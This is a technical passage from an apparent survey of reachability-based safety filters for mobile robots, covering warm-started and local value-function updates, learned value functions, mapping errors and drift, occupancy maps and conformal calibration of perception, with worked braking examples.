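In an ordinary solve, the last term is $l_t(\xi(h))$. Replacing it with a smaller value cannot raise the minimum, the supremum or the infimum, so $W(x,h)$ is at most the ordinary result for every $h$. In the limit $W \le V_t$, so any state with $W > 0$ also has $V_t > 0$.

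Suppose the braking vehicle's known floor grows from 3 m to 5 m, measured from a fixed starting line. When the vehicle is 2.5 m past the line and moving at 2 m/s, the old value is −0.5, because the vehicle needs 1 m to stop and had only 0.5 m of known floor left. Full braking now stops it at 3.5 m, 1.5 m short of the new edge, and $W$ and $V_t$ are both 1.5. If the vehicle is standing still 2 m past the line, $V_t = 3$ but $W = 2$. The cells up to the 3 m mark started from their old, lower values, and the best the vehicle can do is roll forward to the mark, where $W_0 = 2$. Both $W$ and $V_t$ are positive, so in this example the safe set is exact even though some of the values are too low.

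The filter still has to wait until the solver has finished, because values computed over a short horizon are too optimistic. At 4.2 m past the line and 2 m/s, the vehicle has 0.8 m left and needs 1 m to stop, so it will cross the edge. But $W_0$ is 0.8 there, and after the solver has worked through half a second of horizon the value is still 0.05, which wrongly marks the state as safe. An ordinary solve has the same problem, and the lemma shows only that the warm start is no worse.

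In *Reachability-Based Safety Guarantees using Efficient Initializations*, Herbert, Ghosh and colleagues (2019) proved that the converged result is never above the true value function, whatever function the solver starts from. If the failure set has shrunk and the solver starts from $V_s$ everywhere, including the newly freed cells, then every intermediate function is a safe underestimate, so the robot can use it before the solver finishes. However, the values may stop rising before they reach the true value function. From one deliberately bad start, with the wrong slope everywhere, the solver got stuck with the whole state space classified as unsafe. Herbert and colleagues found such cases hard to construct, and even a start made from randomly placed circles converged to the right answer.

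Starting from the old solution doesn't always save time. On a two-dimensional example in which the failure set shrank, their warm start needed 169 steps, compared with 110 for an ordinary solve. The mixed start of Bajcsy and colleagues was 1.7 to 6.7 times faster than a full solve. One likely reason for the difference is that newly freed cells in the mixed start begin at $l_t$ and don't have to climb from negative values, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure.

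### Updating only the cells that change

Even with a warm start, the solver updates every cell at every step. Bajcsy and colleagues therefore add a local algorithm, which works through a queue of cells:

1. Put all newly freed cells and their neighbours in the queue.
2. Give the queued cells their values from $W_0$.
3. Update the queued cells by one time step.
4. Remove the cells whose value did not change.
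5. Add the neighbours of the cells that remain, and return to step 3 until the queue is empty.

A cell's neighbours are the grid points the solver uses to estimate $\nabla V$ at that cell. Changing the value at a grid point affects the gradient estimate, and so the next update, only in cells that have that point as a neighbour. Changes therefore spread outwards from the newly freed region a few cells at a time, and die out where the old values were already right.

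Bajcsy and colleagues argue that this is just another way to compute the warm-started function, so the lemma still applies. Strictly, that requires step 4 to remove only cells whose values have not changed at all, but their description also allows it to remove cells whose values have not changed significantly. In newly freed cells the values can start too high and then fall, so a cell that leaves the queue early may keep a value that is slightly too high. The margin $\varepsilon$ in the filter law has to cover this error as well as the error from the grid.

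The averages from their simulated car are as follows, where "excluded" is the share of states that a method needlessly classified as unsafe.

| Sensor and planner | Full solve | Warm start | Local update | Excluded, warm start | Excluded, local update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, random tree | 45.7 s | 26.3 s | 0.6 s | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Camera, smooth curve | 51.7 s | 12.5 s | 0.9 s | 0.5% | 0.5% |
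| LiDAR, random tree | 21.1 s | 6.1 s | 1.1 s | 0.03% | 0.3% |
| LiDAR, smooth curve | 25.3 s | 3.8 s | 1.2 s | 0.02% | 0.2% |

The local update was 19 to 77 times faster than the full solve and lost very little of the safe set. With the camera and the random-tree planner, the car could travel up to 46 m during one full solve, but only 0.6 m during a local update. However, the comparison counts only the states that were excluded unnecessarily. It doesn't count any unsafe states that were wrongly included, which is the error that removing states from the queue too early would cause.

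### What the timings mean today

These figures come from unparallelised MATLAB code on a desktop processor, for a model with three state variables. Bajcsy and colleagues expected parallel code to be about 100 times faster.

In *Contingency-Aware Planning via Certified Neural Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability*, Muenprasitivej and Aksaray (2026) timed the solver library OptimizedDP on a similar vehicle model with three state variables, over an eight-second horizon. With 25 headings and 64 grid points along each position axis, a complete solve took 0.97 seconds. It took 4.1 seconds with 128 points per axis and 26 seconds with 256. On the coarsest of these grids, solving from scratch now takes about as long as the local update did in 2019. Weekly and Bayen's graphics-processor solver is faster still, even with four state variables.

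A robot with three or four state variables may therefore no longer need a warm start, at least on a moderate grid, but larger models still benefit from one. Herbert and colleagues tested a ten-dimensional quadcopter model, which they could split into two four-dimensional parts and one two-dimensional part. After the quadcopter became heavier and the wind stronger, a warm start reduced the computation from 3.7 hours to 2.8, which is still far too slow for use in flight.

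### When free space disappears

Someone might put a box on floor that the robot has already mapped as free. The framework's assumptions rule this out, but it can happen in practice, so it matters what the update would do.

The local algorithm starts its queue with newly freed cells. If the box is the only change, there are none, so the algorithm stops immediately and the filter keeps using the old value function. The filter would then let the robot drive into a box that is visible to the sensor. A simple fix is to add every cell where $V_s$ now exceeds $l_t$ to the queue and lower its value to $l_t$.

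The warm start over the whole grid doesn't need this repair, because the variational inequality keeps $V$ at or below $l_t$ in every cell. Herbert and colleagues proved that if the starting function is at or above the true solution everywhere, the solver converges to exactly that solution. $V_s$ meets this condition when the failure set grows. (Their printed proposition reverses the inequality between the two failure functions, but the proof uses the correct one.) *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2021) uses the same kind of start after a change in obstacles, disturbance bounds, control limits or model parameters.

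The filter may fail to protect the robot while the solver is running, even if the final answer is correct. The values now approach the solution from above, so any intermediate function may still classify unsafe states as safe. The old function has the same problem, because its safe set includes states from which the robot can no longer avoid the box.

Suppose the braking vehicle moves at 2 m/s with 5 m of free floor ahead, so $V_s = 4$. A box then appears 2 m ahead, which lowers the true value $V_t$ to 1. If the update takes 0.6 seconds and the vehicle holds its speed, it travels 1.2 m before the new value function is ready. It then has 0.8 m left but needs 1 m to stop, so a crash is unavoidable. At constant speed, the update has to finish within $V_t/v$ seconds, which is half a second here, and the filter's own margin shortens that further. At 3 m/s the vehicle needs 2.25 m to stop, so it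 would hit the box no matter how fast the update ran.

A robot that can stop should therefore brake as soon as its map loses free space ahead, and recompute while braking. The old fallback control is not a reliable substitute, because it steers away from the edge of the old free space, which may be towards the box. A vehicle that cannot stop, such as the simulated car, has no equally obvious fallback manoeuvre.

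Tonkens, Toofanian and colleagues (2023), in *Patching Approximately Safe Value Functions Leveraging Local Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, developed a local solver that suits lost free space, although they built it to correct errors in learned value functions. Its queue starts with the cells near the boundary of the safe set. In each pass, the solver applies

$$V(x) \leftarrow V(x) + \Delta \, \min\Big\{0,\; \max_{u \in \mathcal{U}} \nabla V(x) \cdot f(x,u)\Big\}$$

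to the queued cells, where $\Delta$ is a small time step. If the best control can stop $V$ from falling, the cell keeps its value, and otherwise the value drops. Cells that dropped stay in the queue and bring in their neighbours, as long as they are still near the boundary.

For a model without disturbances, Tonkens and colleagues proved that if the queue empties, the solver has found the largest part of the starting set in which the robot can remain forever. The proof applies only to the grid points, not the states between them. To handle the box, a designer could start the solver from the smaller of $V_s$ and $l_t$ in each cell, and the result would be the new safe set. This method never raises a value, so it cannot add newly freed space to the safe set. The guarantee again holds only once the solver has converged, so the robot still needs something safe to do until then.

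Their experiments did not involve moving any obstacles, but they show how much work a local solver can save. On a six-dimensional drone model, a filter using the learned function let 57% of trajectories fail under one test controller. Patching reduced this to 0.7%, with about a hundredth of the updates needed by a full-grid refinement, which still let 16% fail. Tonkens and colleagues suspect that the coarse grid caused the remaining failures.

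### Preparing value functions in advance

Another way to avoid the delay is to solve for many situations before the robot sets out. Borquez, Nakamura and Bansal (2022), in *Parameter-Conditioned Reachable Sets for Updating Safety Assurances Online*, describe each situation by a list of numbers $\beta$, such as the radius of an obstacle or the largest turn rate that a damaged vehicle can manage. They add these numbers to the state and let them stay constant over time, so the enlarged system is

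$$\dot{x} = f(x,u,d), \qquad \dot{\beta} = 0.$$

The failure function and the limits on $u$ and $d$ may all depend on $\beta$. A single DeepReach network learns $V(x,t;\beta)$ for the whole range of $\beta$. When $\beta$ changes, the robot feeds it to the network and gets a new value function without solving the reachability problem again.

In one simulation, an evading vehicle lost half its turn rate while another vehicle pursued it. The adaptive filter switched to the value function for the damaged vehicle, and the evader began evading immediately and narrowly avoided a collision. With a filter that kept the original function, it crashed. But the evader was already inside the new backward reachable tube when the fault occurred, and it escaped because the fault cleared in time. A quick lookup removes the computing delay, but the state can still be unsafe at the moment of the change, as with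 the box.

The largest example had nine state variables and three collision distances, so the network worked in twelve dimensions. An unknown room can take more numbers to describe. Each disk-shaped obstacle needs two for its position and one for its radius, so ten obstacles need thirty. As Muenprasitivej and Aksaray point out, the designer also has to fix the number of obstacles before training. Borquez and colleagues give no formal guarantee for the learned sets, and they leave changes that a few numbers cannot describe to future work.

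Tonkens, Yip and colleagues (2025), in *From Space to Time*, keep the obstacles fixed and adapt to unknown wind. A drone that descends between buildings may meet stronger wind at each metre. A value function for the wind it has just measured would be too optimistic, and one for the strongest possible wind may never let it leave the open sky. Their solution uses the fact that a wind that varies from place to place looks, to a moving drone, like a wind that varies over time. They train a value function for disturbance bounds that grow steadily at a given rate. In flight, the filter estimates the present disturbance $\bar{d}$ and its recent rate of change $r$, and computes

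$$t_{\text{return}} = \frac{d_{\max} - \bar{d}}{r},$$

the time until the disturbance could reach its maximum $d_{\max}$. A positive value then means that the drone can get back within that time to a region where it can withstand the worst wind.

In 50 simulated flights using grid solutions, this filter violated safety in 2%, compared with 96% for a filter that switched between value functions for constant wind. Planning for the worst wind everywhere led to no violations but kept the drone much further from its goals. With a learned value function instead of grid solutions, this filter's violation rate rose to 34%. Tonkens and colleagues attribute most of this rise to errors in the network, since many of the violations happened outside the windy areas. In five hardware flights with artificial disturbances added to the position measurements, the drone never crashed with this filter but crashed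 in four out of five with the switching filter. The learned filter does not account for new obstacles, because the failure set is part of what the network learned.

### Generating a value function from a map

A network that takes the whole map as input doesn't need a fixed list of obstacles. Muenprasitivej and Aksaray use a Fourier neural operator, a network that maps one function on a grid to another. Each layer converts its input into waves of different frequencies, multiplies these by learned weights and converts the result back. Their network maps the obstacle function to a value function over position, heading and time. They credit the idea to HJRNO, a network by Li and Chen (2025) that handles varying obstacle maps in a similar way but has no safety certificate.

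Their safety requirement also differs from the one used so far. The robot knows several disk-shaped safe regions in advance and must always be able to retreat into one of them within eight seconds. With the sign convention used here, $V > 0$ means it can do so without hitting a known obstacle, whatever the disturbance.

Unseen space does not count as an obstacle, so the sensor must reach further than the robot can travel in eight seconds, which is 8.23 m at a top speed of 1 m/s plus the largest disturbance. Any obstacle that could interfere with the retreat is then already on the map. This argument holds only if obstacles are static and the sensor detects everything within range in all directions. It would fail if one of the disk-shaped obstacles were hidden behind another.

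The training data consisted of 250 maps with 1 to 16 obstacles each, for which OptimizedDP had computed the value function. Since the network only approximates these solutions, Muenprasitivej and Aksaray add a statistical test every time the map changes:

1. Choose a level $c \ge 0$ and take all states with a predicted value of at least $c$.
2. Draw $N$ of these states at random, all equally likely, and simulate the retreat from each one without disturbance.
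3. Count a retreat as failed if it comes too close to an obstacle or does not get far enough into the safe region. The required clearance grows with time and bounds how far any permitted disturbance could push the robot off course. After eight seconds it is about 0.55 m.
4. If $k$ retreats failed, accept the level when

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{N}{j} \epsilon^j (1-\epsilon)^{N-j} \le \beta.$$

The left side is the probability of seeing at most $k$ failures if the true failure rate were $\epsilon$. When this probability is tiny, the true rate is almost certainly lower than $\epsilon$. The violation level $\epsilon$ is set at 5%, and $\beta$ is the permitted chance that the test wrongly accepts a set. The method tests 30 levels at once, divides a total $\beta$ of one in a million equally among them, and keeps the lowest level that passes, since it gives the largest set. The same sample of 7,652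 simulated retreats is used for all 30 levels, because the sets are nested. If every level fails, the planner uses a stricter level of 1.055, which passed a similar test beforehand on random maps with a violation level of 0.5%.

The certificate covers a whole retreat and every permitted disturbance, but only for a starting state drawn at random from the accepted set. It does not bound the risk at any particular state. Suppose the network is wrong only in 3% of the set, a thin strip beside the obstacles. The set would pass the test, yet a planner that takes short routes past obstacles might spend much of its time in that strip. The certificate also does not bound the risk over a whole journey, in which the robot visits many states that are far from a uniform sample.

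This problem did not appear in the simulations. Muenprasitivej and Aksaray tested the stricter level on 4,000 new maps, with one retreat on each. Two retreats failed because the robot reached the safe region too late, but none ended in a collision. They then combined the certified sets with two planners, one of them SCRAMPPI, on 20 maps each. Every state the robot visited was in the true safe set, and the planner needed the stricter level in only 6 of 2,367 certifications under disturbance. The accepted sets covered about 78% of the true ones, so certification excluded some safe states.

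On maps with three obstacles, the operator missed about 1% of the true set before certification, while a parameter-conditioned DeepReach network missed 15%. DeepReach wrongly included slightly fewer states, 0.09% compared with 0.19% for the operator. The comparison somewhat favours the operator because it was trained on exact solutions, while DeepReach was trained using only the equation.

Computing and certifying a new value function took 0.33 seconds on the coarsest grid and 3.1 seconds on the finest, 2.9 and 8.4 times faster than OptimizedDP. Unlike the warm start, the network computes each value function from the current map alone, so it handles new and removed obstacles in the same way. For a robot with only three state variables, however, OptimizedDP may be the wrong baseline. Weekly and Bayen's solver handled nine times as many cells as the coarsest grid in a twentieth of the time,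 though on a different problem and different hardware. If that speed carries over to this task, the robot could solve the equation directly, without a network whose errors need a statistical certificate.

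## Mapping errors and false free space

Every proof so far has assumed that the regions a map marks as free are empty. False free space is a region that the map marks as free but that contains an obstacle. The filter treats it as clear and lets the robot drive in.

False free space arises when an obstacle is missed or misplaced. A missed obstacle, such as a glass door, is within the sensor's view but is not detected. A misplaced obstacle is detected correctly but recorded in the wrong place on the map because the robot's estimate of its own position is wrong. The usual cause is localisation drift. Many robots estimate their position by adding up the small movements measured between camera frames, a technique known as odometry, so small measurement errors accumulate.

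Maps can also contain phantom obstacles, which are places marked as occupied although the floor there is empty.

### Which premise each error breaks

A missed obstacle breaks the premise that perception never reports occupied space as empty. Bajcsy and colleagues leave noisy sensors to future work.

An obstacle can be misplaced on the map even when the sensor reading was right, because the robot doesn't know its state exactly. Agrawal, Kim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Certifiably-Correct Mapping for Safe Navigation Despite Odometry Drift* that drift in the robot's estimated pose (position and orientation) enters in two places. The robot uses that estimate to convert what the camera saw into map coordinates when it records an obstacle, and it uses a newer estimate when it later checks whether a place ahead is free. If both estimates are off by the same amount, the errors cancel, so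 a map can be 2 m out of line with the building and still correctly place a wall the robot saw a second ago relative to the robot. The harm comes from drift between recording and lookup, so the oldest parts of the map are the least reliable. Distant parts are also less reliable, because a heading error of one degree shifts a point 1 m away by 1.7 cm and a point 10 m away by 17 cm.

Mapping software usually marks the whole line from the camera to a detected obstacle as free. If an error in the estimated pose puts a wall 0.3 m too far away, the map shows free space where the wall actually begins. If the error puts the wall too close, the robot only stops early. A sideways error at a doorway has both effects, because it shifts one door post into the passage on the map and the other away from it.

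A phantom obstacle doesn't violate the assumptions of the collision proof, which allows the map to show less free space than there is. The robot takes a detour or stops short of its goal. *AquaBEV-Nav*, a 2026 paper on underwater robots, likewise links false occupied regions to lost traversable space and false free regions to collision risk. It adds that good overall accuracy doesn't necessarily make a map useful for planning. For example, a map with 99% of its cells correct can still omit a chair in the robot's path.

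Phantoms can also reduce safety if the mapping software is allowed to reclassify free space as occupied. Suppose a phantom appears just in front of a vehicle that cannot stop in time. The value at the current state drops below zero, and the fallback control then follows the trajectory with the shallowest intrusion into any obstacle, real or phantom. The vehicle may therefore clip a real wall to avoid driving deep into a phantom.

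### Hitting a wall that is on the map

The braking vehicle drives at 2 m/s towards a wall that the map shows 0.3 m too far away. Ignoring the margin $\varepsilon$ for the moment, the filter commands full braking when the mapped distance equals the stopping distance of 1 m. The true distance is then 0.7 m, and after 0.7 m of braking at 2 m/s² the speed is

$$\sqrt{2^2 - 2 \cdot 2 \cdot 0.7} \approx 1.1 \text{ m/s}.$$

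The vehicle hits the wall at this speed even though the filter evaluated the right formula, switched at the right value and applied maximum braking, as designed.

If the map places a wall too far away by $e$, the vehicle hits it at $\sqrt{2ae}$ whenever the stopping distance is at least $e$. This impact speed doesn't depend on the approach speed, so a vehicle at 4 m/s also hits the wall at 1.1 m/s. A vehicle that approaches at less than 1.1 m/s reaches the wall before the filter brakes. A missed obstacle is worse because the vehicle may not brake at all before the impact. The vehicle in the first section hits the unmapped chair at its full 2 m/s.

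The 0.42 m margin covers the time between two checks. The vehicle can use up all of it before the next check, so it cannot be relied on to protect against map errors as well. The designer would have to add another 0.3 m, which requires knowing that the map is never wrong by more than that.

### Why more looking makes the union worse

If the sensor once reports a chair's position as empty, that position stays in the union that makes up known free space, even if a hundred later frames clearly show the chair.

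Looking more often even makes such a map less reliable. If each look at an occupied cell has an independent probability $q$ of a false "free", the probability that the union contains the cell after $n$ looks is

$$1 - (1-q)^n.$$

With $q = 1\%$, this is 1% after one look and 63% after a hundred.

A map that can correct its errors must be able to remove space previously marked as free. This violates the assumption that known free space only grows, and the correction may leave the robot too close to the obstacle to stop.

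### Occupancy probabilities, thresholds and inflation

The standard way to let later readings correct earlier ones is to store a probability of occupancy for each cell. After a reading $z_t$, Bayes' rule updates the odds that the cell is occupied:

$$\frac{\Pr[\text{occ} \mid z_{1:t}]}{\Pr[\text{free} \mid z_{1:t}]} = \frac{\Pr[z_t \mid \text{occ}]}{\Pr[z_t \mid \text{free}]} \cdot \frac{\Pr[\text{occ} \mid z_{1:t-1}]}{\Pr[\text{free} \mid z_{1:t-1}]}.$$

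If the sensor is right 90% of the time, each "occupied" reading multiplies the odds that the cell is occupied by 9, and each "free" reading divides them by 9. If the odds start even, one false "free" reading followed by two correct readings leaves them at 9 to 1 in favor of occupied. Updating the odds this way corrects occasional random errors, which the union never does.

The update treats every reading as independent evidence. If a sensor fails to detect a glass door and reports it as free every time, after ten readings the odds are about 3.5 billion to 1 in favour of free space. Drift can also leave errors in the map, because the readings that would correct a cell may land in neighbouring cells.

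Many consistent readings of a cell also slow correction. After 100 "free" readings, it takes more than 100 "occupied" readings to change the cell's label, which is over three seconds at 30 frames a second. Designers can avoid this by limiting how much evidence a cell may accumulate. *ERA* (2026) applies such a limit in a robot that searches for objects and uses a neural network to predict depth from colour images. The predictions add phantom obstacles that can close off a route, and later views that show free space in the same place can reopen it. Within a single frame, obstacle readings override free-space readings, and parts of the map with no new evidence stay unchanged. The rule that removes phantom obstacles could presumably also remove a thin real obstacle that later frames fail to detect.

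A reachability filter needs every cell labeled free or occupied, so a threshold converts the map's probabilities into labels. With a single threshold, cells whose values fluctuate around it keep switching, so the edge of the free space shifts with them. *Layered Safety* (2026) uses two thresholds. A cell becomes occupied only when its confidence value rises above the upper threshold and free only when the value falls below the lower one. In between, it keeps its previous label. This steadies the map but doesn't correct an error that every reading shares. A stricter threshold for free space removes some false free space but creates more phantom obstacles, and no practical threshold would mark the glass door as occupied.

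Inflation means enlarging every mapped obstacle by a fixed distance. An inflation of 0.3 m would have saved the braking vehicle, but it would also shrink a 0.9 m doorway to 0.3 m. Inflation cannot help with a missed obstacle if the map has nothing nearby to enlarge. It is also the wrong remedy for drift, because drift can grow past any fixed distance.

Agrawal and colleagues argue that if the inflation grows with the drift, the mapped obstacles can only get larger and might eventually fill the whole map.

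### Shrinking free space as drift accumulates

Agrawal and colleagues shrink the free space instead. When a region's boundaries become too uncertain, the region becomes unknown space again, and the robot can add it back to the free space the next time the camera sees it. They call a map correct if everything it marks as free is free relative to the robot's current position and orientation. The map may drift relative to the building as long as it stays correct about the robot's surroundings.

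One version of their method stores for each point $p$ the distance $\hat d_k(p)$ to the nearest obstacle, as of camera frame $k$. When the robot moves on to the next frame, the software reduces every stored distance:

$$\hat d_{k+1}(p) = \hat d_k(p) - \sqrt{\lambda_{\max}(\Sigma_p)}.$$

The matrix $\Sigma_p$, enlarged by a safety factor $\kappa$, describes how uncertain this one movement has made the point's position relative to the robot. The square root of its largest eigenvalue is the radius of a sphere that, by assumption, contains every place the point could be. The distance to the nearest obstacle changes by at most one metre per metre travelled, so everywhere in that sphere it is at least the distance at the centre minus the radius. If the stored distances never overstated the true ones before the movement, they don't afterwards either.

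In their simulations, the error of each movement has the same standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction, in metres for position and in radians for rotation. The reduction then works out at

$$\sqrt{\kappa}\,\sigma\sqrt{1+r^2}$$

for a point $r$ metres from the robot. With $\sigma = 0.001$ and $\kappa = 3$, a point 2 m away loses 3.9 mm per frame, or about 12 cm a second at 30 frames a second. If it had a metre of clearance when the camera last saw it, it drops out of the free space after about nine seconds.

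The other version describes free space as a union of polytopes (convex bodies with flat faces). At each frame, it moves every face inwards by the largest uncertainty at any of that face's corners. Obstacles may touch the faces of the polytopes the software builds, so a smaller shift could leave an obstacle inside.

The stored distance can serve as the failure function $l$ of a reachability filter. Because it never overstates the true distance, a value function computed from it never overstates the true value at that moment. But the stored distances now shrink with time, as they do when pedestrians may be hiding out of view. If the clearance outside the camera's view shrinks by at most $c$ metres a second, a vehicle braking from speed $v$ at deceleration $a$ needs a clearance of $v^2/(2a) + cv/a$ metres to stop there. With $v = 2$ m/s, $a = 2$ m/s² and $c = 0.12$ m/s, that is 1.12 m instead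 of 1 m.

Agrawal and colleagues tested the maps in eight scanned rooms and offices, with a simulated camera and odometry that drifted by 1–3%. These are the results for the polytope maps, with the range over the eight environments.

| Polytope map | Obstacle points inside claimed free space | Deepest intrusion | Claimed free volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps everything | 6.9–19.2% | 85–191 mm | 17.6–63.3 m³ |
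| Keeps the last two seconds | 0.02–0.92% | 9–22 mm | 3.6–15.7 m³ |
| Certified | at most 0.005% | at most 1.7 mm | 2.6–12.5 m³ |

Forgetting everything older than two seconds brings most of the improvement and leaves slightly more free space, but nobody has matched the two-second limit to the drift. With more noise in the odometry, the share of obstacle points in the free space of one office rose from 0.3% to 4.7%. In the certified map of the same office, the share still rounded to 0.0%, and the free volume fell from 12.5 to 10.6 m³.

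The distance maps did worse. Without certification, 35–62% of the obstacle points lay in claimed free space. Certification reduced this to 0.01–2.4%, with intrusions of up to 141 mm. Drift cannot explain all the remaining errors. In one office, even with nearly perfect odometry, 1.9% of the obstacle points lay in the ordinary map's claimed free space and 1.35% in the certified map's. Agrawal and colleagues suspect thin objects, such as plant leaves and table and chair legs, near which the scans are inconsistent. They also cite the map's 20 mm cells as a possible cause.

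In a hardware test, an operator who could see only the front camera's picture and the map drove a rover through a narrow tunnel, explored the corridors beyond and then reversed back. The camera faced away from the tunnel on the return, so the rover had to rely on what it had recorded earlier. A simple filter simulated each command half a second ahead and blocked forward or backward motion if the simulated path left the free space. The rover hit an obstacle when it used the ordinary map, which showed the rover in the middle of the tunnel, but stopped 15 cm short when it used the certified map. Other trials gave the same results.

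The amount of shrinking for the rover depended partly on a guess. The method requires the uncertainty of each single movement, and Agrawal and colleagues knew of no leading odometry system that reports it. They estimated it by assuming a correlation of 0.99 between the errors of successive pose estimates. If the robot barely moves between frames, that makes the variance of a single movement 2% of the accumulated variance. A correlation of 0.999 would have made it 0.2% and reduced the shrinking to about a third. The experiment therefore shows that shrinking can prevent a collision, but not that this amount was right.

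The lost volume may matter less than the table suggests. A planner can use the ordinary map to choose a route while the filter checks safety on the certified map. In a room of about 40 by 20 m, with a camera that maps up to 8 m ahead, the certified free space typically extended about 12 m from the rover.

### How errors per frame add up

A perception system that is right in 99% of frames sounds reliable. If the errors are independent, the probability that 100 frames in a row are all correct is

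$$0.99^{100} \approx 37\%,$$

and at 30 frames a second, 100 frames take 3.3 seconds. To be right throughout with 99% probability, the system would have to be right in 99.99% of frames. This matters most for a union map, which keeps every false report.

Real errors are correlated. Successive frames show the same chair from almost the same angle in the same light, so a detector that misses it once will probably miss it again. Like the pointwise guarantee in the first section, the per-frame error rate therefore gives very little information about the whole run unless the correlation is also known. Correlation also takes away the benefit of repeated observations, which occupancy probabilities rely on.

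The certified map has a similar problem. Its proof assumes that every frame's error stays inside the sphere, but normally distributed errors can be arbitrarily large. By Agrawal and colleagues' formula, $\kappa = 2$ covers only 43% of cases, not the 97% they state in a footnote, and covering 97% would take a $\kappa$ of about 9. Even at 97%, the chance that all 2,000 frames of a simulated run stay within the bound is practically zero.

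The maps do much better than this suggests, probably because the method adds up worst-case errors, while independent errors partly cancel. With $\kappa = 3$ and a standard deviation of 1 mm per frame, the method subtracts at least 17 cm over 100 frames, whereas 100 independent errors typically add up to about 1 cm. But if the odometry were off by 2 mm in the same direction in every frame, the error would reach 20 cm and could exceed the reduction. The simulations do not test this case because their errors were independent from frame to frame. Agrawal and colleagues name outliers and non-Gaussian errors as open problems.

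Research on localisation may provide better error bounds. In *Provably Guaranteed Polytopic Uncertainty Quantification for SLAM*, Zeng, Gao and colleagues (2026) compute guaranteed sets of possible poses for simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM), using measurement errors calibrated from data.

### Calibrating perception for a whole room

A guarantee for the whole environment avoids multiplying probabilities over frames. *Perceive With Confidence* (2024), which Mei, Dixit and colleagues (2025) later extended in a journal article of the same title, obtains one for robots that perceive obstacles with a pre-trained neural network. The network stays as it is. The method calibrates how far to enlarge the boxes that the network draws around obstacles, using conformal prediction, a statistical technique that turns errors on past examples into a bound for a new one:

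1. Draw $N$ rooms at random from the kind of environment in which the robot will work.
2. In each room, sample many robot states and find the smallest enlargement that makes the boxes cover the true obstacles from every one of these states. This number is the room's score.
3. Sort the scores and take the one with rank $\lceil (N+1)(1-\epsilon) \rceil$, counting from the smallest. Here $\epsilon$ is the permitted share of rooms in which perception may fail.
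4. Enlarge every box by this amount when the robot is at work.

If a new room comes from the same distribution, its score is equally likely to take any of the $N+1$ places in the ranking. With probability at least $1-\epsilon$ it is therefore no larger than the chosen score. With 400 rooms and $\epsilon = 0.15$, this standard version of the rule picks the 341st score. (The probability averages over possible sets of calibration rooms. A promise about the particular set drawn takes a somewhat higher rank.)

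Each score depends on the worst state in the room, so the bound covers all states and holds wherever the planner sends the robot. A calibration over average views could fail, because the planner's route determines which views the network receives and may include more of the difficult ones. The bound also extends to the union map. In a room where it holds, no report from any sampled state contains false free space, so the union of the reports contains none either. States between the samples are covered only if perception changes little from one sample to the next.

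Mei and colleagues tested the method in indoor environments containing objects that were absent from both training and calibration. They report that the results support the safety assurances and that the robot was safe significantly more often with their method than with the baselines.

The formal guarantee applies only to rooms from the same distribution as the calibration rooms. For other rooms, the evidence has to come from tests, and small tests leave the failure rate uncertain. At 95% confidence, 100 rooms without a collision would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 3%, and three failures in 30 rooms with a rate of up to 24%.

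Enlarging the obstacles leaves the robot less free space. Two chairs 1.5 m apart have no gap between them once each is enlarged by 0.75 m. The risk no longer accumulates over frames, but it still accumulates over rooms. With a permitted risk of 15% per room, a robot has only a 20% chance of passing through ten independent rooms without a perception failure.

Conformal prediction can also calibrate the map's object labels. *Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Using Conformalized Semantic Maps* (2025) gives each cell a set of possible labels instead of only the most likely one. In one example, the most likely label for a cell with a person in it is often "tree", which allows the robot to come too close. The calibrated set contains "tree", "human" and "free-space", so the planner keeps the distance required around a human. This planner completed more missions than planners that used the most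 likely label or uncalibrated sets, but its paths were longer.

### Glass, thin legs and unfamiliar objects

Transparent objects are the clearest gap in these guarantees. Infrared depth cameras often fail to detect windows and glass doors, and stereo cameras struggle with plain walls, which have no texture to match. Agrawal and colleagues assume that the camera detects every obstacle point in its field of view and exclude these cases from the paper's scope. Their certified map could therefore label the space occupied by a glass door as free. A conformal guarantee covers glass if it appears as often in the calibration rooms as in the rooms where the system is deployed. However, the calibration rooms in which the network misses the glass would then either increase the enlargement or use up the permitted failures.

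Thin objects cause smaller errors, but these errors also remain after certification, as the distance maps showed. The remaining intrusions of up to 14 cm are several times the width of a chair leg, so a filter that relies on such a map would still need a margin.

Mei and colleagues' tests on unfamiliar objects are encouraging, although the formal guarantee does not strictly extend to objects that were absent from the calibration rooms. *CoSMO* (2026) is designed for open-world settings, where objects outside the original list of labels may appear. An expert labels these objects to extend the list, and the guarantee is only as reliable as the expert's labels. Performance declined gradually when an object-detection network replaced the perfect expert, but how labelling errors affect the guarantee remains an open question. *CoSMO* also enlarges obstacles according to their type, and the enlarged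 regions often blocked narrow corridors and doorways. Task success fell only slightly where another route existed.

A runtime monitor checks the map while the robot is moving. The simplest one compares the current sensor reading with the map and brakes when an obstacle appears in space the map marks as free, which helps only if there is still room to stop. In *Anytime-Valid Sequential Verification for Sensing-Efficient Robot Navigation under Perception Uncertainty* (2026), a planner chooses a route through a grid, and a separate gate measures a cell repeatedly before allowing the next move. The gate's statistical tests are "anytime-valid", meaning that their error bound holds no matter when the measuring stops, so the robot can take few measurements where the evidence is clear and more where it isn't.

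Such a gate works well against random noise, but it cannot catch an error shared by all of a sensor's measurements. The novelty detector of Richter and Roy, described earlier, reacts to surroundings unlike the training data even when the readings agree. Both might still miss a glass door in an otherwise ordinary hallway, and detecting it may require a second kind of sensor whose signal does not pass through glass, such as sonar.

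## State estimates with a bounded error

Even with a perfect map, a robot must evaluate $V$ at its own position and speed, which it can only estimate. The simplest approach, certainty equivalence, treats the state estimate $\hat{x}$ as the true state. The filter evaluates $V(\hat{x})$ and, near the boundary, applies $u^*(\hat{x})$. Certainty equivalence is optimal for linear systems with Gaussian noise and a quadratic cost, but no such result holds for collision avoidance, where overestimating the distance to a wall can cause a collision that an equal underestimate at another time can't undo.

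For the braking vehicle, overestimating the distance has the same effect as mapping the wall too far away, and underestimating the speed makes the error worse. If the vehicle estimates that it is 1.1 m from the wall and moving at 2 m/s, but is 0.9 m away and moving at 2.1 m/s, $V$ is 0.1 at the estimated state and −0.2 at the true state.

### A margin for the error

Suppose the true state $x$ is never further than a known distance $e$ from the estimate, and $V$ has Lipschitz constant $L$, meaning that it changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. Then

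$$V(x) \ge V(\hat{x}) - L e,$$

so $V(\hat{x}) > Le$ proves that the true state is safe at this moment.

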